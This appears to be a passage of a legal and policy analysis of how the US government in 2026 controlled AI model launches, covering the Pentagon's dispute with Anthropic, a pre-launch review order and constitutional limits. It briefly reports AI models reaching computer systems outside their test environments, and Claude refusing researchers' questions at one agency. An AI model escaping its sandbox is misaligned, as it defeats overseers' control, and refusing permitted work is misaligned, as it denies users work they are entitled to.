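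The act's allocation power comes closer to a ban. It lets the president control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and under Commerce's rules an order can forbid their use for a particular purpose. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to bar exports of masks and medical gloves without its approval. But before controlling general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the item is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship to civilians. Masks were scarce in 2020, and chips may be scarce now, but a developer can copy a model at almost no cost. Officials might therefore be able to ration servers during a real shortage, but a model's danger would not satisfy the scarcity requirement.

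The president can also use the act to demand information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on it to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar demand could have given officials Anthropic's records on Fable 5's safeguards, but they would have needed some other power to act on them.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply more, not to limit what it supplied. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he might use the act to make the company provide its models without restrictions it considered essential. Anthropic could have challenged even that, because Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms.

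### How the Pentagon's contract dispute began

Hegseth made the threat during a dispute over two contract terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

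In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Google later accepted such terms for classified work, though both say their agreements respect the same two limits.

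On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

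That last sentence came closer to a ban on sales than anything else in the dispute. Amazon does business with the military and also sells access to Claude. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made Amazon choose between the two. If other cloud companies had faced the same choice, Anthropic might have had trouble serving anyone. But the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this part of the order, and they did not defend it.

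### Two statutes and two rulings

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Judge Rita Lin suspended Anthropic's designation under this law on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that Congress meant the law to cover hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

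The government offered little evidence for the designation. Its whole explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or switch off a model installed on the Pentagon's systems, and the government dropped the argument. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given the company no chance to respond before the designation.

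The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

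ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic says that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would interfere with work the contract allowed. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because they read the 2018 act as requiring no bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

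The two courts also took different views of much the same evidence. By Steptoe's account, the D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on a military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin's version makes both incidents look minor. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and a buyer can reasonably worry about a product that sometimes refuses to work, even if the supplier means well. The court also resolved doubts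 about the law in the government's favour.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

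The designation under the 2018 act was therefore still in force going into December 2026. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's decision against the other designation stands unless a higher court overturns it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal.

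### What exclusion does to a launch decision

Losing government work does not stop a company from selling to anyone else. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview a month after the Pentagon's designation. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 six days later.

But exclusion can make it expensive to refuse an official request. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. This was the company's own estimate in a lawsuit, and it assumed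 that the ban on dealing with military contractors would survive. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld should cost much less. Still, a developer that receives a polite request to delay a launch now knows that refusing could lead to a similar dispute with the government.

The government would find it hard to justify a supply-chain designation as a penalty for the launch. The statutes concern risks to the products that agencies buy, and the Pentagon's copy of a model does not become less reliable because 70 more companies can use it. Agencies have less conspicuous options, such as letting a contract expire or choosing another supplier, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remains free to do either. The First Amendment may still protect a company if the real reason is to punish its speech, but the company would struggle to prove the motive behind an ordinary purchasing decision.

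An agency could also write a contract that requires a developer to get its consent before offering a new model widely, and the government could enforce that term like any other. Hegseth's January order shows how quickly one department can demand the same clause from a whole industry. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates the contract, because its terms become the administration's policy in practice. The public and Congress would have little say in those terms. But a developer could avoid them by turning the contract down, which the largest ones can probably afford to do.

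Officials can credibly threaten to drop a developer only if the government can do without its best model. By April agencies were already asking for Mythos, which also weakens the threat.

### The missing power

The table compares the powers as they would apply to an American developer. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Power | Trigger | Whom it could cut off | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
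| IEEPA | Emergency over a foreign threat | Foreign users, and others in deals with a foreign interest | Days | Poor fit for sales between Americans; exemption for informational materials |
| Executive Order 13873 | Technology under a foreign adversary's control | American users of that technology | Months | Does not fit an American supplier |
| Defense Production Act: priority | A defence need | Nobody, though other customers may wait | Days to weeks | The developer can add capacity |
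| Defense Production Act: allocation | Shortage of something essential to defence | Possibly civilian customers | Weeks | Danger is not a shortage |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Risk to systems the government buys | Agencies, and contractors on their government work | Days | Does not affect other sales |

These laws let officials act only when there is a foreign interest, a shortage, or a government purchase, so a model's danger is not enough by itself. They are weakest in the most ordinary case, where an American developer uses US servers to sell a model to American customers. Export controls do not directly cover that case either, although the June order had the effect of covering it.

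Trump's June executive order on testing frontier models invokes no statute, so it does not fill this gap in the government's powers. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not lawfully have made the arrangement compulsory without authority from a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Until Congress grants that authority, officials who want to keep a dangerous model from American customers have to rely mainly on the developer's cooperation.

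## Government review before launch: how voluntary is it?

Trump set out the government's main plan for getting that cooperation in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The plan is formally voluntary for developers. But just over three weeks later, OpenAI was offering its newest model only to companies that the government had approved. Critics concluded that the United States was licensing AI models without a licensing law.

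### What the order provides

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review of powerful models, in consultation with several other offices. Under the text that the White House published, the review has four parts:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are above it and therefore count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.
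2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), makes the final decision on which models are covered, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers and can keep the tests secret. But it also uses these models for its own work, so it has a stake in who else gets them.

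According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the system is voluntary but developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. That applies more to labeling models than to testing them. The NSA's director can label a model as covered without the developer's consent, but the order gives him no way to make a company hand over a model for testing before launch. The label creates no duties for a developer that stays out of the review, but it could still hurt the developer, because the Commerce Department could cite a classified finding that the model is dangerous in its next export-control letter.

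The order does not provide for officials to approve or reject a model. A developer gives officials access to examine the model, and after at most 30 days it can release the model to partners, whatever the officials concluded. The 30 days cover only the period before partners get access. As the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the public usually gets a model some time after partners do, so a general launch could come considerably later.

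Trump also disclaimed any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this clause applies only to the section of the order about the review. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Lutnick therefore did not breach the order when he sent his letter to Anthropic ten days later, although many readers thought Trump had just ruled out such a step.

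The order is just as loosely worded on the joint choice of partners, and it leaves open who decides if the developer and the government disagree. Officials may want a say so they can add partners as well as keep some out. A developer choosing alone might start with its largest customers. Trump also told CISA in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

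### How the May draft differed

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes his explanation: "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) adds that he reportedly worried that it would slow American companies competing with Chinese models. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order cut this to 30.

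Reports from the spring leave it unclear whether the draft would have been compulsory. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing The New York Times, described plans for a formal government role in vetting all new models before they reached the market. Some officials preferred letting the government see models first without the power to block them. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) later said that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks. But Arnold & Porter describes the draft as *asking* developers to share their models, and IAPP calls the 90-day review voluntary.

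These accounts are consistent if officials debated a compulsory review and then left it out of the draft. In that case, the developers who lobbied against the draft got the review shortened but did not change its legal force. The shorter review was still worth a lot to them because delay is expensive.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Voluntary testing was already routine before the order. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of models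 the public could not yet use.

Trump's order does not name CAISI, though it includes the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the officials to consult. When Axios asked why CAISI was missing, the Commerce Department declined to answer, and a White House spokesperson said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. CAISI still did the testing of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had been showing the government GPT-5.6 for about a month when two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government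 had tested and approved it. The order provides for testing but not approval, and the agencies had not yet written the framework that was supposed to govern the review.

OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, Axios reported, but had not expected that officials would have to approve each customer. On the day of the preview, Altman wrote on X that this was "bad news", and that the company had been planning an "open access launch" (the Center for American Progress quotes the post). In its own announcement, OpenAI mentioned the government's request, but also said that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased launch. OpenAI may therefore have chosen some of the caution itself. But it seems very unlikely to have chosen to start with about 20 customers, given Altman's post and the objections to the limits that it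 raised in the same announcement.

The government supported a broader launch soon afterwards, but only if the extra testing raised no concerns. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The same article reports that CAISI took part in the testing. OpenAI announced that night that the model would go public on Thursday, 9 July, and it did (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), after a preview of 13 days.

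In *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the approval. But OpenAI soon said that it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Fortune (2026), so the claim no longer depends on one anonymous source. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and made many changes during the talks. The talks were close to a licensing process if officials required those changes before launch, but closer to ordinary product testing with an influential tester if OpenAI wanted to make them anyway.

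### Who picked the trusted partners

On 26 June, the day of OpenAI's preview, Lutnick sent Anthropic a list of more than 100 institutions that could use Mythos 5. Officials were now deciding which organisations could use the newest models of two competing developers. Lutnick's list was legally binding because of the export controls, while OpenAI had only agreed to a request. A bank on neither list could not use either model. The government had published no criteria for inclusion, and the executive order gave the bank no right to challenge its exclusion.

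Fortune reported that the government had to clear OpenAI's customers first. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with officials, which could also mean that the company chose the names and officials did not object. The order calls for collaboration, which could mean either. If officials rejected any names that OpenAI proposed, publishing those names would show how much of the choice the government made.

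Trump's order also gave the Treasury and its partners 30 days, until 2 July, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This body might look like a natural judge of who should get early access. The White House (2026) announced it later in July as Gold Eagle. Open-source developers and companies that run critical infrastructure work with several agencies to receive reports of flaws and get them patched. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would look for the flaws, according to CyberScoop.

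However, there is little sign that Gold Eagle chooses any developer's partners. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) treats it as separate from the review of new models, and by the time the White House announced it on 14 July, officials had already approved OpenAI's first customers and allowed the general launch. Gold Eagle could still influence the timing of later launches. If its staff can use a restricted model to find flaws before the public gets it, each extra week gives them more time to arrange patches. That is a sensible use of a delay, but it also gives officials a reason to want a delay even when the developer's safeguards are good.

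### The framework nobody published

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported confirmation that it was complete but gave no details. Trump had told the agencies to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. The companies can hardly have had much influence on the final wording, although the framework was expected to follow the kind of testing they had already been through.

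The White House did not publish the framework. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, drawing on an Axios report, complains that outsiders will not learn which companies it covers, what criteria officials use, or who the trusted partners are. As of 10 September, there was no publication date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place.

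On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. In their letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They feared that customers at home and abroad would switch to Chinese models if they thought access to American ones could stop without warning. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still pressing for answers in October.

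The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Despite the agreement, the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists points that were still unclear in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

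Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which techniques worry the government most. But the NSA could keep its test questions secret and still explain what a high score means. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials publish the capabilities or amounts of computing power that trigger a review, while keeping the detailed tests classified. Export rules already use published measures, such as processor speed. Publicly describing the worrying capabilities would reveal little that developers and attackers do not already know. A computing threshold would be easier to apply but would soon go out of date, as Dean Ball has argued about such thresholds in general.

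The secrecy also makes it harder to say how voluntary the review is. The framework might require participating developers to wait for an answer before launching, set out what happens if officials find a problem, or promise participants that the government will not take a model offline after reviewing it. A small developer that did not attend the briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing any of this. The largest developers presumably know more but have shown little interest in describing the framework publicly.

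### How officials handled the next launches

OpenAI submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for government review before launching it on 3 September. Altman called the process "productive", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI released the model first to business users in its Daybreak programme, with a version for paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow. Altman said the launch had taken longer than he hoped, but it isn't clear whether the review caused the delay.

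Officials seem to have treated Astra more gently than GPT-5.6, although Astra reached the "critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below it. A licensing system based on danger should have been stricter with Astra. But both versions of Astra blocked its most advanced cyber capabilities, so officials may have had little left to ask for. OpenAI had also learned in July what they wanted. Developers who know a regulator often make the changes they expect it to want before they apply, so a review that ends without any demands can still have influenced the product.

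Less information is available about Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK's AI Security Institute and two private organisations as outside testers before the launch, but no US agency. A US agency may still have tested the models, since Anthropic had promised on 30 June to give government testers expanded early access to important models, and breaking that promise would have been risky. The British tests partly answer one of Conner's questions, because a ban on all sharing with foreign governments would have prevented them if it had applied to Anthropic.

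In November Anthropic also seemed to have much more control over who got its restricted model than it had in June. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's own verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Some business customers can use the model through a security product without joining either programme. Anthropic also let Fable 5.2 answer more requests. In early testing, its filters blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's, though the company says they are just as robust. If officials still approved such choices, they did so privately.

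### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump announced another voluntary arrangement on 29 September. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord to a series of incidents in which models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

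Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board would oversee everything. The Accord is broader than the NSA's test because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones. But the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of these commitments requires a company to ask permission before launching a model or adding users.

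Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) concludes that the White House had apparently moved away from the closer scrutiny it ordered in June. The companies agreed, however, that writing the commitments into law might eventually make sense. The scheme resembles Ball's plan to audit companies instead of approving launches, except that he wanted the government to license the auditors. Under the Accord, a company can choose and pay an auditor that no public body has vetted.

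The administration later met the six companies and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. The deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the administration has not announced any penalty for missing them.

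The Accord did not replace the June order, so a developer can now face audits under one and a secret review under the other. The government testers may also have become less independent. Officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This might only help agencies coordinate, but a developer that has quarrelled with the president would have more reason to worry about a technical review if his staff could influence it.

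### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration says developers still decide when to release their models and to whom. The text of the order supports this, and so does Trump's talk of self-policing. IAPP reported that when he signed the order, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". A company may well want a government test even if it could refuse one, because the NSA can find weaknesses the company missed, and the company can then tell customers that officials had no objections.

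Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. He argues that the steps together did, because the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can use it. He thinks the June letter to Anthropic works as an implied threat to every other developer. A company can respond to such a threat whether or not the courts would find it unlawful. According to an analysis on Mondaq, refusing review can also bring closer national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Fenwick points out that the government is also a large customer.

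Ball had predicted de facto licensing when Trump signed the order. In Hyperdimensional he wrote on 26 June that events had proved him right, citing both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is much better evidence, because its launch can fairly be described as de facto licensing. Government testers had used Fable 5 before its launch, so Anthropic did not lose the model for skipping a review. Officials acted when Amodei would not withdraw it, which showed other developers that refusing an urgent request could have serious consequences. Two weeks later OpenAI received its own request, about GPT-5.6. It dropped its plan for an open launch, let officials approve its customers, made changes, and waited for permission to launch.

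The case is weaker for the launches since August. Officials reportedly asked for no changes to Astra, and by November Anthropic was deciding who could use Mythos 5.2 through its own programme. No developer is publicly known to have declined a review since the agencies completed the framework, so there is no public case from this period to show whether a developer would suffer for declining. The government may have relaxed as it gained experience with such models, or developers may have learned to satisfy it without being asked.

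Anthropic's promises of 30 June extend to future models, and Lutnick can restore the licence requirement if the company breaks them. Government review may therefore be close to compulsory for Anthropic. It may be fairly voluntary for OpenAI and Google, since there is no public sign that either made a similar promise.

In one respect, a real licence would be better for a developer than the current review. A licence holder usually knows what the agency examined and can challenge the agency for withdrawing permission without a good reason. A developer that completes the June review has no such protection, because the order leaves export controls unchanged and creates no enforceable rights, and giving officials early access did not protect Fable 5.

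Several documents would help settle the argument. The framework would show whether a developer has to wait for an answer and what happens if officials object. Messages between OpenAI and the government in June would show whether anyone mentioned export controls, and which of the later changes officials had insisted on. A list of completed reviews, with dates and results but without technical details, would show whether any company had launched a model over an objection. If several had done so without consequences, it would be hard to keep calling the system a licence.

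A public refusal would be an even better test of whether the review is voluntary. A developer with a covered frontier model might decline the review, or launch the model after officials had asked it to wait. If officials only said they disagreed, as they did in April when Anthropic wanted to add 70 organisations, the review would be voluntary for that company at least. An export-control letter the following week would suggest the opposite, unless officials could point to a specific new danger. Lost government contracts would be harder to interpret, because an agency can usually find an ordinary reason to buy from someone else. The hardest case for officials would be a developer that planned to publish the model's weights, because they could not wait to see how the launch went and would have to find a law that let them block it beforehand.

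## What the Constitution and the courts allow

Even if officials had a law they could use to block a launch, the developer could challenge them in court. It might argue that the government was suppressing speech, that Congress never gave officials the power they claimed, or that they had denied it a fair hearing. No court has ruled on these arguments in a case about blocking access to an AI model, so lawyers have to reason from disputes over encryption software, 3D-printed guns and paperback books.

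### Whether weights, code and answers are speech

The First Amendment might protect a model's training code and its answers but not its weights. Engineers write and read the code, and people read the answers, but nobody can usefully read the weights.

The best-known precedent on code is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated such software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. A federal court in California agreed with him that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption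 rules before the court ruled.

Mark and Scher use the Bernstein case to distinguish algorithms from weights. Engineers discuss algorithms much as Bernstein discussed Snuffle, but nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one. Weights give instructions to a machine, which makes them more like object code.

The litigation over gun files began with a government notice similar to the June letter. In 2012 a company called Defense Distributed posted files that let people print working plastic guns. In May 2013 the State Department told the company that it might have exported technical data without authorisation, and the company took the files down. It later sued, failed to get a preliminary injunction, and settled in 2018 (Pitman, 2023, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*).

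The company also sued New Jersey, which restricts giving such files to people without a gun-making licence. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Krause, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026). *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* (The Firearm Blog) reports that the complaint failed because it gave too little detail about how anyone used the files to communicate ideas. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expression to qualify for First Amendment protection.

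Everytown Law, which supports gun control, reads the ruling as confirming that states may restrict these files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. Although the company lost, the ruling shows future plaintiffs what to put in a complaint.

A developer that sells hosted access would struggle to show that its weights meet the Third Circuit's test, because it keeps them secret and can hardly claim to use them to communicate. A university laboratory that publishes weights alongside a paper, so that other researchers can study how the model works, would have a much better case. This is awkward for regulators, because publication is the step where their mistakes would matter most.

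A model's answers are easier to defend as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the user's speech, produced with a tool, even when the tool's output isn't what the user intended. They doubt that a court would recognise the model itself as a speaker. But American customers may not need the model to count as one, because the First Amendment also protects listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad by post, although its foreign authors had no obvious First Amendment rights.

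This is probably the best free-speech argument against an order like the one in June, which cut customers off from answers on every subject because a few answers might be dangerous. The argument would be weaker against an order that blocked only exploit code. In 2000 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, declined to protect trading software whose customers were meant to follow its buy and sell signals mechanically. A model that sends commands straight to an attack tool looks similar to that software.

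### A ban compared with a licence

Even if a court found that a model's answers are speech, the government could still regulate them if it did so in the right way. Courts are most hostile to a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids a particular publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Under the test usually drawn from that case, which comes from a concurring opinion, a court may block publication only if it will "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

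In 1979, the government persuaded a district court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Mythos has since given officials better evidence, but its ability to find serious flaws still falls short of showing that damage will surely follow a launch.

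They put a rule that developers need approval before opening API access or publishing weights in a different category, the administrative prior restraint. This is a licensing scheme, and courts can accept one even for speech if it has four safeguards, which the Supreme Court developed in cases about film censorship and parade permits. The June letter would do badly on all of them:

- *Clear standards for granting or refusing permission.* Lutnick gave none.
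- *A prompt decision.* His order ran "until further notice".
- *Review by a court.* Export law closes the usual route.
- *A burden on the government to justify refusal.* The presumption of denial left Anthropic to argue for permission.

The government's unpublished testing framework would have trouble with the first safeguard if it ever became compulsory.

A licensing scheme needs fewer safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone says. For example, a city can require a permit for any large gathering in a park, though it still needs standards to guide the official who issues it. Courts also judge content-neutral rules more leniently. The government has to show that the rule substantially serves an important interest, whereas a rule aimed at particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling one.

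A test of hacking ability could fall on either side of this line. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software because the government was concerned with what the software did, including a ban on posting code that unlocks DVDs. But a model acts mostly by producing text, and a rule against instructions for biological weapons plainly concerns content. Mark and Scher think approval rules would include both kinds of restriction. They contrast safety testing with the refusal of DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. An American agency that required such a refusal would almost certainly lose in court.

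They also think safety rules could survive the stricter test, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Supreme Court let the government bar an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that any attack was imminent. The precedent helps a government that fears future harm. But the ban in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with listed groups, and everyone remained free to speak independently. An order that takes a model away from the public affects far more people who have nothing to do with the danger. A rule that let the public use a model but required filters on its most advanced cyber work would be much easier to defend.

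### Why officials need a clear statute

A developer could argue that Congress never gave officials the power to block its model, and two recent Supreme Court decisions help with that argument. If the argument succeeded, the developer would not need to show that its model was speech.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The agency relied on its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of such economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a general scheme for approving AI models would raise a major question, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in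 2024.

The second decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if it has been consistent. The reading BIS adopted in June departed from its own cloud opinions, so it would carry little weight.

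Government lawyers would answer that Congress deliberately gives presidents broad powers over national security, and that the major questions doctrine does not apply there. Three justices nevertheless relied on the doctrine in the February tariff case under IEEPA. A challenge based on the doctrine would be strongest against a claimed power over every model launch. It would be weaker against an order confined to Chinese military users, since Congress plainly had such users in mind when it wrote the export laws.

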